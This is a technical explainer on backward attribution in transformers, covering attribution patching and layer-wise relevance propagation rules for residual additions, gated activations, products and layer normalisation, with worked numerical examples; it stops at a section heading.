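# Propagating attribution backward through a transformer: attention, layer normalisation, residual connections and pruning

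## What a backward attribution pass computes

Attribution means dividing a model's output among the parts that produced it. For a language model, the output is a score for one possible next word, and the parts are the words of the prompt and the internal components that process them. A backward attribution pass starts at the score and works towards the input one operation at a time, dividing each operation's share among its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use these passes because a single pass assigns a share to every component.

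Backward attribution is easy to describe but difficult to apply to a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, because the outputs of some transformer operations cannot be cleanly divided among their inputs.

### The transformer as a graph

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that pass information to one another by adding vectors. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components.

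Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the position $i$ that receives the information, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each position $j$ that might supply it. The product of query and key is the attention score for the pair. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The head then writes $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ into the stream, where $W_O$ is a learned matrix. A head therefore has two paths, a value path that carries the content and a query-key path that determines the weights.

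An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It maps the stream to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and maps the result back. In GPT-2 and most of its successors, layer normalisation is applied to the input of every layer and once more after the last one. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that maps the final stream to one logit per token in the vocabulary. A logit is the token's raw score before conversion to a probability.

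A transformer's components form the nodes of a graph. An edge runs from each component to every later one, because the later component's input is a sum that includes the earlier one's output. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers keep to explain a behaviour.

### The indirect-object task

Tests of these methods often use sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave such prompts to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

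Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. The three main classes are Duplicate Token Heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice; S-Inhibition Heads, which turn later attention away from the repeated name; and Name Mover Heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers still use the task partly because they can compare their results with this known circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives that reason and some practical ones: the answer is a single token, and the template varies along controlled dimensions.

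A difference of two logits is also a better target than a single logit. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that much of the model's computation goes into establishing that the text is English and that a name should come next. That computation should favour both candidate names about equally, so its effect largely cancels in the subtraction.

### Gradient times input

The backward pass starts from the target $f$, here the logit difference. If we ignore the final layer normalisation, $f$ is the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed vector, the unembedding of "Mary" minus that of "John". The stream is a sum of component outputs, so $f$ splits into one dot product per component, and these add up to $f$ exactly, apart from constant terms.

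But a Name Mover Head's share is an interim result. The head copied the name from an earlier position, and it attended there because of what the S-Inhibition Heads had written. The pass needs a rule for going back through the Name Mover Head to reach the S-Inhibition Heads.

The default rule multiplies an activation by the derivative of the target with respect to it:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

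$R(x_i)$ is the attribution score of $x_i$; for a component whose activation is a vector, the scores of its entries add up. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show how this global formula becomes a local one. Let an operation turn inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is a sum with one term for each output: how fast $y_j$ changes with $x_i$, times how fast $f$ changes with $y_j$. Multiply that sum by $x_i$, and replace $\partial f / \partial y_j$ by $R(y_j)/y_j$, which is the definition of $R(y_j)$ rearranged:

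$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i}{y_j} \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} \, R(y_j)$$

The backward pass divides each output's score among its inputs. If the operation is linear, $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, input $x_i$ receives the fraction $w_{ji} x_i / y_j$, which is the share of $y_j$ that $x_i$ contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods with a local sharing rule for each kind of operation, starts from this division and calls the scores relevance.

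Such rules usually come with a conservation requirement, which says that the scores entering an operation on the backward pass must have the same sum as the scores leaving it, $\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j)$. If every operation meets this requirement, the scores at the input sum to $f$ and are literally shares of it.

For a linear function, gradient times input gives scores that sum to the output. If $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the scores are 6 and 2, and the output is 8. This fails for a product of inputs. If $f = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 6 and the derivatives are 3 and 2. Both inputs therefore score 6, and the total is 12 because the rule counts the full output once for each factor. The same kind of product occurs in an attention head, which multiplies weights by values when both depend on the input.

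A function that levels off produces the opposite error. Let $f$ be the smaller of $x_1 + x_2$ and 1, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The output is 1, but a small change in either input does not change it, so both derivatives are zero and none of the output is assigned to either input.

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the scores sum to the output whenever scaling all inputs by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. This condition for conservation is slightly weaker than linearity, the condition given in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and a network of linear maps and rectifiers without constant terms meets it. A product fails because doubling both inputs quadruples it. Constant terms also break conservation. If 5 is added to the linear example, the output is 13 but the scores still sum to 8, because the 5 cannot be attributed to any input. *Full-Gradient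 Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no set of input scores can both sum to the output and express purely local importance.

In transformers, Ali and colleagues identify attention heads and layer normalisation as the two places where gradient times input breaks conservation badly.

### Patching, exact and estimated

Conservation is an accounting property, and a set of scores can balance perfectly and still mislead about what the model does. The usual check is an intervention. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt but overwrites a single component's activation with its value from a second prompt, then lets everything downstream recompute. On the indirect-object task the second prompt might swap the two names. Write $M(a)$ for the target as a function of the component's activation $a$, and $a'$ for the replacement.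 The effect is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

Agreement with such interventions is what the field calls faithfulness. The price is one forward pass per component, and that adds up.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the experiment with a straight-line estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Covering all components takes three passes, two forward to compute the activations on both prompts and one backward to compute every gradient. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. If the replacement is zero, the formula becomes $-a \cdot \partial M / \partial a$, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed, so gradient times input can also be used to estimate the effect of deleting a component.

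Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges. For the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, whose input is $x_v$, the score is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}.$$

Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ measures what would happen if only $v$ received the changed output of $u$. Exact patching needs a forward pass per edge, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Edge attribution patching needs only three passes in total, because the input $x_v$ is the sum of everything flowing into $v$, and the derivative with respect to one term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the whole sum. Each edge's score then takes one dot product. Syed and colleagues rank the edges by absolute score and keep a chosen number of the top ones.

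The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the component and the model. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found it good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream, where the patch is a large change. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that estimated and exact edge scores shared only 27% of their variance. Their method still recovered the previously published circuit better than ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges by exact patching, on two tasks out of three. A ranking can be useful even when the scores behind it are inaccurate, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits are themselves imperfect.

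Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out where the error comes from. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$,

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

They found that the curvature of the whole network is 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and that the two barely correlate (0.04). Inspecting a component therefore doesn't show whether its score is reliable. They propose computing the quadratic term, which takes one more backward pass, and comparing it with the estimate. Where the two are of similar size, the score may have the wrong magnitude or even the wrong sign.

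The estimate also fails completely if the target is the divergence between the patched and unpatched models' predictions. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, where the gradient is taken, so every derivative, and therefore every score, is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task measures such as the logit difference.

### Three questions

An attribution score can measure any of three things: how the output divides among the parts, how it responds to a small change in one part, or what happens when a part is removed. For a linear function without a constant term, all three give the same numbers once the slopes are multiplied by the inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly distinguishes the response to infinitesimal changes from the effect relative to a baseline, and notes that the two agree only when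 the model is linear. The toy functions show how much these measures can differ.

| Function and inputs | Output | Division | Slopes | Gradient times input | Drop when one input goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (2, 1) | 8 | 6 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) | 6 | 3 and 3, if the factors count equally | 3 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| smaller of $x_1 + x_2$ and 1, at (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.8 and 0.2, if in proportion to size | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

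Conservation fixes the total attribution but not how it is split. A rule that gave the whole product to $x_1$ would also conserve the total. Whoever designs the rule has to choose the split, and for attention this means deciding how much credit goes to the content a head moved and how much to the weights that selected it.

When Wang and colleagues patched only the direct route from GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads to the logits, the logit difference dropped sharply, so these heads hold a large share of the output. But when the researchers knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Giving the Name Movers most of the credit is therefore correct for the intact model but a poor predictor of the knockout. Nanda observes that the backup heads' adjustments largely cancel over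 a full patch but not partway along it, so a straight-line estimate from the slope tends to flag such heads as important when exact patching does not.

Activations can also be removed in different ways. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set activations to zero, an arbitrary value that later layers never normally encounter, so they switched to averages over similar prompts with unrelated names. The results of patching also depend on its direction. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Patching one of them from the good prompt into the bad one restores the answer, which shows that the head is sufficient. Patching it from the bad prompt into the good one changes nothing, because the second head still works. If the model needs both heads, the first patch doesn't restore the answer, but the second one breaks it.

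Isolating a circuit also means removing many components at once. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that accurate effect estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit stays faithful when everything outside it is patched jointly. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit this way. They replaced every head outside it with its average output, and the model kept 87% of the logit difference.

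## Linear maps, residual additions and gated nonlinearities

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to find out which pixels an image classifier relied on. Their rules suited layers that multiply inputs by weights, sum the results and apply a simple activation function. Transformers contain such layers, but they also add whole vectors to the residual stream and multiply together signals that both depend on the input. The original rules needed extending to handle these operations.

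### The first relevance scores for transformers

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to rank the attention heads of translation models. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads. The researchers started from the logit of the model's preferred next word, passed relevance back as far as one encoder layer, and summed the relevance of each head's neurons there.

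In every layer a few heads scored far above the rest. Many of these attended to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, and the top head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A separate experiment supported the ranking: when the researchers fine-tuned the model with a penalty on the number of active heads, the heads with clear positional or grammatical roles stayed active longest. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points.

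Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, propagated relevance all the way back to the input words, which ranking heads doesn't require. A translation model predicts each new word from the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already generated, and they wanted to measure how much each contributes. They chose LRP because its conservation requirement lets the two contributions be read as shares of one total. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer. It also dropped sharply when they replaced the existing translation with random text, even a single random word, which fits the known tendency of such models to produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

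These shares depend on the choice of rule. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, because the contribution maps looked unreasonable to them when they gave negative contributions equal weight. This choice, made by eye, meant they could not detect source words that counted against the prediction.

### The proportional rule and its variants

On a linear map $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, LRP applies the proportional rule described earlier, with a small positive number $\epsilon$ to keep the denominator away from zero:

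$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{y_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(y_j)} \, R(y_j)$$

This is the epsilon rule. For $\epsilon = 0$, ordinary backpropagation can compute it as gradient times input, without division, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

The stabiliser reduces extreme relevance scores but loses some of the relevance. Suppose two contributions of 10 and −9.99 give an output of 0.01. The proportional rule then multiplies the output's relevance by 1,000 for the first input and by −999 for the second. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 halves both factors, but half of the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues point out that the value of $\epsilon$ is somewhat arbitrary and matters most where the output is small, which is also where the scores are hardest to interpret.

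Biases absorb relevance as well. In the earlier example of $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 5$, the bias absorbs 5 of the output's 13, and this share is not propagated further. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) therefore describes relevance as conserved except for the share that biases and stabilisers absorb. Arras and colleagues use this to test the code by setting all biases to zero and checking that the input tokens' scores sum to the logit. For layer normalisation and softmax, Voita and colleagues (2020) instead divided the constant term equally among the inputs. This conserves the total but credits the inputs with a term that none of them influences.

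Other variants favour positive evidence. The gamma rule, as Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, present it, increases the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ji} + \gamma w_{ji}^+)}{\sum_k x_k (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)} \, R(y_j)$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if two inputs of 1 have weights 10 and −9 and the output relevance is 1, their scores are 10 and −9 with $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$ the scores shrink to about 1.8 and −0.8, and as $\gamma$ grows they approach 1 and 0. If the inputs are non-negative, that limit is the rule Voita and colleagues used in 2020, which ignores negative contributions. Arras and colleagues report that gamma and positive-only rules have worked better on the convolutional layers of image models, while the plain epsilon rule has worked well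 for language.

### Residual additions

A residual addition is a linear map with two inputs, the stream and a component's output, both with weight 1, so the proportional rule applies directly. If the stream holds 10 at some entry and a component adds −9, the result is 1, and an output relevance of 1 splits into 10 and −9. These parts correctly sum to 1, but each is about ten times the total in magnitude, and they have opposite signs.

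Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, identified this as a source of numerical instability. In their example, the summands $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$ always add up to 1, but their scores grow without limit as $a$ increases. A transformer makes two such additions per layer, so large scores can build up. The gamma rule doesn't help, because the summands' opposite signs come from the activations and both weights are positive.

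Chefer and colleagues' remedy is to rescale the scores after each addition. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the summed scores that the proportional rule assigns to the two vectors, and $S$ the sum that arrived from above. Every score in $u$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u},$$

and the scores in $v$ by the same expression with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. In the example, the 10 now receives 10/19 and the −9 receives 9/19. Lee and Millan Arias get the same numbers from a simpler rule, which divides each entry's relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the summands.

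| Rule for 10 + (−9) = 1 | Score of 10 | Score of −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | −9 |
| Positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |
| Chefer and colleagues' normalisation | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Absolute values (Lee and Millan Arias) | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The normalisation loses the sign of the opposing vector. Chefer and colleagues prove that each vector's summed score now lies between zero and the total, so a component that lowers the output appears to raise it modestly. An individual entry that raises the output can also appear to lower it. If the −9 is the sum of two entries scoring −12 and 3, the normalisation multiplies both by −1/19, giving 0.63 and −0.16.

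The bound also does not apply to single entries. If the stream holds (10, −9) and the component adds (−9, 10), the result is (1, 1). When each entry of the result has a relevance of 1, each vector's scores sum to 1, so the normalisation changes nothing and the large individual scores remain.

Rules that aren't strictly proportional also make the scores depend on the order of the additions. Suppose three components write 10, −9 and 1 into the stream, for a total of 2. The proportional rule gives them scores of 10, −9 and 1 whatever the order of the additions. Under the absolute-value rule, the component that writes 1 scores 1 if it writes last, but about 0.09 if it writes first, followed by the −9 and then the 10.

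Large, opposed scores can be accurate. If the sum is the target, deleting the −9 raises the output from 1 to 10, as its score of −9 implies, whereas a score of 0.47 would suggest that the output falls. The proportional scores are also more useful for finding a circuit, since a component that works against the answer is part of the mechanism. Computing them as gradient times input avoids dividing by a near-zero sum, so they are large only when the activations or gradients are. The implementation that Arras and colleagues describe leaves all linear operations, including additions, to ordinary backpropagation.

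Chefer and colleagues wanted heat maps, for which losing the sign matters less. Their method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient and discards negative results anyway. They tested it on an image transformer by masking pixels from the most relevant down, which should make accuracy fall sharply if the map is good. Accuracy averaged 17% over the test, against 42% for an earlier version of LRP. But the method combined several changes, and none of their reported ablations removed the normalisation, so its contribution is unknown. Arras and colleagues excluded both this method and the 2020 rules of Voita and colleagues from their comparison, on the grounds that both impose conservation by rescaling afterwards and that other researchers had found them numerically unstable.

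### Activation functions

An elementwise activation function has one input and one output, so conservation leaves no choice about the split. All the relevance of $y = g(x)$ must go to $x$:

$$R(x) = R(y)$$

This is the identity rule, which Voita and colleagues in effect applied in 2019 by ignoring activation functions in the backward pass. However, according to Arras and colleagues, early LRP implementations for transformers passed no relevance through the MLP layers, and the first to cover a complete transformer dates from 2023.

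Gradient times input obeys the identity rule for ReLU, which outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Most language models use smoother functions. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and SiLU multiplies it by the logistic function of $x$. Both therefore multiply $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1 that also changes with $x$. Because the gradient includes the change in the gate, gradient times input multiplies the relevance by $x g'(x)/g(x)$, where $g$ is the activation function. For GELU this factor is 1.29 at $x = 1$ and −0.53 at $x = -1$, so a neuron with an input of −1 passes relevance back with the wrong sign.

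The fix is to freeze the gate, that is, to treat it as a constant during the backward pass. Arras and colleagues replace the function by

$$\hat{y} = x \cdot \left[\frac{g(x)}{x}\right]_{\text{frozen}}$$

The value of $\hat{y}$ equals $g(x)$, so the model's output doesn't change. The derivative of $\hat{y}$ with respect to $x$ is now $g(x)/x$, so multiplying the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ by $x$ gives $R(x) = g(x) \, \partial f / \partial y = R(y)$. At $x = 0$ the output and its relevance are both zero, and the code can set the derivative to zero.

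Attribution scores can satisfy conservation and still predict the effects of interventions poorly. A neuron's input is the sum of contributions from many components. Suppose one contributes 3 and another −2, giving a GELU neuron an input of 1 and an output of 0.84. The table compares each contribution's score with the drop in the neuron's output when that contribution is deleted.

| | Contribution of 3 | Contribution of −2 |
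|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.25 | −2.17 |
| Identity rule | 2.52 | −1.68 |
| Drop in output on deletion | 0.89 | −2.15 |

Only the identity scores sum to the output, 0.84. Both rules overstate the effect of deleting the 3, because without it the gate closes and the −2 hardly gets through. For the −2, the gradient rule is almost exactly right and the identity rule understates the effect. Freezing the gate lets us measure what each component contributed given how far the gate was open, but not which component opened it. Replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, a trained sparse substitute, is one way to avoid this problem.

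### Products of two signals

Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, which compute two linear maps of the stream, apply SiLU to one of them and multiply the results entry by entry. Both factors depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a scalar example for queries and keys that also applies here. Let the input be $X = 3$ and the two weights 4 and 5. The factors are 12 and 15, and their product is 180. This leaves out SiLU, which would change the 12 by less than one part in 100,000. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to $X$ is $4 \cdot 15 + 5 \cdot 12 = 120$, so gradient times input gives $3 \cdot 120 = 360$. But setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by only 180, its full value.

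Gradient times input always gives each factor of a product $z = ab$ the full relevance $R(z)$. The halving rule gives each of them half:

$$R(a) = R(b) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(z)$$

In the example each factor now passes 90 back to $X$, for a total of 180. Arras and colleagues implement the rule by freezing half of the product:

$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{2} ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2} ab\right]_{\text{frozen}}$$

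The value is still $ab$, but only the first half has a gradient. With $n$ factors, the same argument gives each of them $1/n$.

Achtibat and colleagues adopted the rule for transformers in 2024 under the name "uniform rule". Edin and colleagues credit them with justifying the equal split by Taylor expansion and by Shapley values. Both arguments are short for a single product.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus one term per input, each a derivative times the input's distance from the reference. For a product $ab$, if both factors are zero at the reference and the derivatives are taken at the actual inputs, the terms are $b \cdot a$ and $a \cdot b$, which sum to $2ab$, twice the true product. Because the terms are equal, sharing relevance in proportion to them, as Voita and colleagues did in 2020 for functions that don't fit the linear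 rule, gives each factor half.

Shapley values come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players by averaging each player's added value over all the orders in which the players could join. In a product $ab$ where both factors start at zero, the factor that joins first adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds $ab$. Each factor joins second in one of the two orders, so its average is $ab/2$.

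Both arguments depend on a baseline of zero. If the factor that equals 12 here is usually about 10, and we use 10 as its baseline instead, the Shapley value of its change from 10 to 12 is 15, and the other factor gets the remaining 165 of the 180. Zero is a natural baseline for a gate that is usually closed, but less so for one that is usually half open.

In 2019, Voita and colleagues had instead split a product's relevance between its factors in proportion to their values. For 12 and 15 this gives 80 and 100. If one weight were ten times smaller and the other ten times larger, the factors would be 1.2 and 150, and the first would receive less than 1% of the relevance, although the product and the model's behaviour would be the same. Factors of opposite sign can also nearly cancel in the denominator, as summands can in a residual addition. The halving rule avoids both problems.

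Chefer and colleagues' normalisation has trouble with additions, but it gives the same result as the halving rule when applied to a product. The two summed scores both equal $S$, so the rescaling factor is exactly one half.

When both factors come from the same input, as in the example, the split doesn't affect the final score because all the relevance returns to $X$. The split matters when one component determines the gate and another supplies the content, in which case the halving rule credits them equally. The main alternative freezes one factor and gives all the relevance to the other, as Ali and colleagues do by freezing attention weights.

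Edin and colleagues apply the halving rule at three places in a transformer: the gated MLP product, the query-key product, and the product of attention weights and values. They report that combining the rule with a frozen normalisation scale improved results considerably more than either change alone.

Arras and colleagues compared complete sets of rules on almost 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and a noun of the opposite number to the subject stands between the subject and the verb. They checked how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. For GPT-2 small, gradient times input succeeded in 26% of sentences, slightly below the 28% for random scores, while two versions of LRP reached 71% and 74%. For Llama-3.2-1B, gradient times input succeeded in 37%, random scores in 24%, and the two versions of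 LRP in 69% and 88%. Both versions of LRP also change how relevance passes through attention and layer normalisation, so the improvement can only be attributed to the whole set of rules.

### Applying the rules automatically

New architectures have tended to need their own LRP code because existing libraries attach rules to modules, such as attention layers, and each new kind of module needs a new rule. Lee and Millan Arias try to remove this work with DynamicLRP (December 2025), which attaches rules to the elementary operations that make up modules, such as additions, matrix products and reshapes. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

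The absolute-value rule requires the values of $a$ and $b$, but the software doesn't store them for the addition $a + b$ because its derivative is 1 with respect to both inputs. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, called a Promise, and keeps moving towards the input until it finds stored values. It uses these to recompute $a$ and $b$, splits the relevance and sends the shares along the path it has already travelled. Recovering the values adds computation, but the total still grows with the size of the graph in the same way as in an ordinary backward pass.

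DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes (99.92%) in 15 models. The models included GPT-2, Llama, image classifiers, speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model built without attention. Of the 25 uncovered nodes, 24 were a variant of a splitting operation in Mamba.

Coverage means only that each operation has a rule. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the scores on four models. On two question-answering models, the highest-scoring token fell within the correct answer in 94% and 95% of cases, close to the 94% published for an earlier transformer implementation of LRP. On two image models, they masked the most and the least relevant regions separately and measured the difference in effect. DynamicLRP scored 1.46 on an image transformer, the same as the earlier implementation, and 1.77 on a convolutional network, slightly better than the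 1.69 of a standard LRP library. They did not run such tests on Mamba or on Llama, which has gated MLPs.

The image transformer also needed manual choices. Lee and Millan Arias set $\gamma$ to 130 for its convolutional layer and 0.001 for its linear layers, and they sent no relevance through the softmax. Their list of 47 operations treats layer normalisation and attention as single operations, each with its own rule. DynamicLRP can apply such rules to a new model without new code, but someone still has to choose them.

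## Layer normalisation and the frozen scale

We could split the logit difference exactly into one share per component at the start only because we ignored the final layer normalisation. It divides the residual stream by a normalisation scale computed from the stream itself, so a component that changes the scale changes how much every other component's output contributes to the logit difference. A backward pass goes through the same kind of division at the input of every attention and MLP layer. Ali and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient times input loses almost all of the total attribution at these divisions.

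### Why the scores collapse

Leaving aside a learned gain and bias that come afterwards, layer normalisation turns a vector $x$ with $H$ entries and mean $\mu$ into

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero (it has nothing to do with the epsilon rule). Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times input then gives

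$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_j R(y_j).$$

The factor in brackets equals $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting, and a variance of 4.67, about two millionths of the total remain.

Their proof treats the two halves of the operation separately. Subtracting the mean is linear and conserves the total, so the loss must come from the division. Write $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \mu$ for the centred entries and $\sigma$ for the scale, the square root in the formula above. The derivative of one output is

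$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sigma} - \frac{\tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_j}{H \sigma^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is the effect of an entry at a fixed scale, and the second is its effect through the scale. Multiplying by $\tilde{x}_i$ and summing over $i$ gives $y_j$ from the first term and $-y_j \mathrm{Var}[x]/\sigma^2$ from the second, which cancel almost completely.

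The cancellation follows from scale invariance. Doubling the input doubles both the numerator and the scale, so with $\epsilon = 0$ the output stays the same. The sum of gradient-times-input scores is the rate at which the output changes when all inputs grow in proportion, so the scores sum to zero. Euler's theorem covers all the cases so far. If multiplying the inputs by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, the scores sum to $k$ times the output. For a linear map $k$ is 1, for a product of two inputs it is 2, and for layer normalisation it is 0.

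The vector (3, −1, −2) has a mean of 0 and, with $\epsilon = 0$, a scale of 2.160. Its first normalised output, which is the target in this example, is 3/2.160 = 1.389. At a fixed scale, raising the first entry would raise this output at a rate of 0.309, but the scale also grows, which reduces the rate by 0.298. Multiplying the remaining slope of 0.011 by 3 gives the first entry a score of 0.033. The other two entries score 0.055 and −0.088, so the three scores sum to zero. The entry of 3 scores lower than the −1, even though it is the reason the output is large.

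The same thing happens at the end of GPT-2. Every route to the logits passes through the final normalisation, so if we score each component by gradient times input along its direct route, the scores at the last position sum to about zero, however confident the model is.

Ali and colleagues describe $N$, their counterpart of $H$, as the number of tokens in the input sequence, which would mean averaging each channel over positions. Language models instead take the mean and standard deviation over the hidden dimensions, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) do in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) likewise defines the operation on one token's vector at a time. The algebra is the same for any set of numbers normalised together, but in a language model the collapse happens separately at each token position.

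### Freezing the scale

The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant in the backward pass. Layer normalisation then becomes a linear map, centring followed by multiplication by a fixed number, and the proportional rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, (\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{H})}{\sum_k x_k \, (\delta_{kj} - \frac{1}{H})} \, R(y_j)$$

The scale cancels from the fraction. In the example, the scores become 0.926, 0.154 and 0.309, which sum to 1.389. The two negative entries get positive scores because they lower the mean, which is subtracted from the 3.

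Nobody has to code this fraction. In PyTorch, the usual software library for such models, the change is one call in the line that divides by the scale:

`y = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / std.detach()`

Calling `detach` freezes `std`, and gradient times input on the modified model then gives the rule's scores. Freezing `std` also saves time because there is less gradient to compute. With attention weights frozen as well, Ali and colleagues needed 0.012 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient times input.

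Arras and colleagues write out the version with gain and bias. The gain multiplies each output by a constant, which does not affect the argument. The bias absorbs some relevance, as in any linear layer.

Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\left[\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{H}\sum_k x_k^2}\right]_{\text{frozen}}}$$

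Here $w_i$ is the gain. RMSNorm is also scale-invariant, so its scale needs to be frozen too. Each output then depends only on its own input, and the rule reduces to $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$. For (3, −1, −2), whose mean is already zero, RMSNorm with a gain of 1 also outputs 1.389 for the first entry, but the frozen scores are 1.389, 0 and 0, because RMSNorm does not subtract a mean that depends on the other entries.

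Leaving out the rule at even one layer can ruin the scores without raising an error. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies relevance propagation to image transformers, gives an example from timm, a popular library of image models. The library defines its own variants of layer normalisation, which a change to the standard class may not affect. Each token's relevance then sums to exactly zero at a layer that uses an unmodified variant. The code for *HiLRP* therefore modifies every variant by name and aborts if an unmodified normalisation runs.

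### Tests on classifiers

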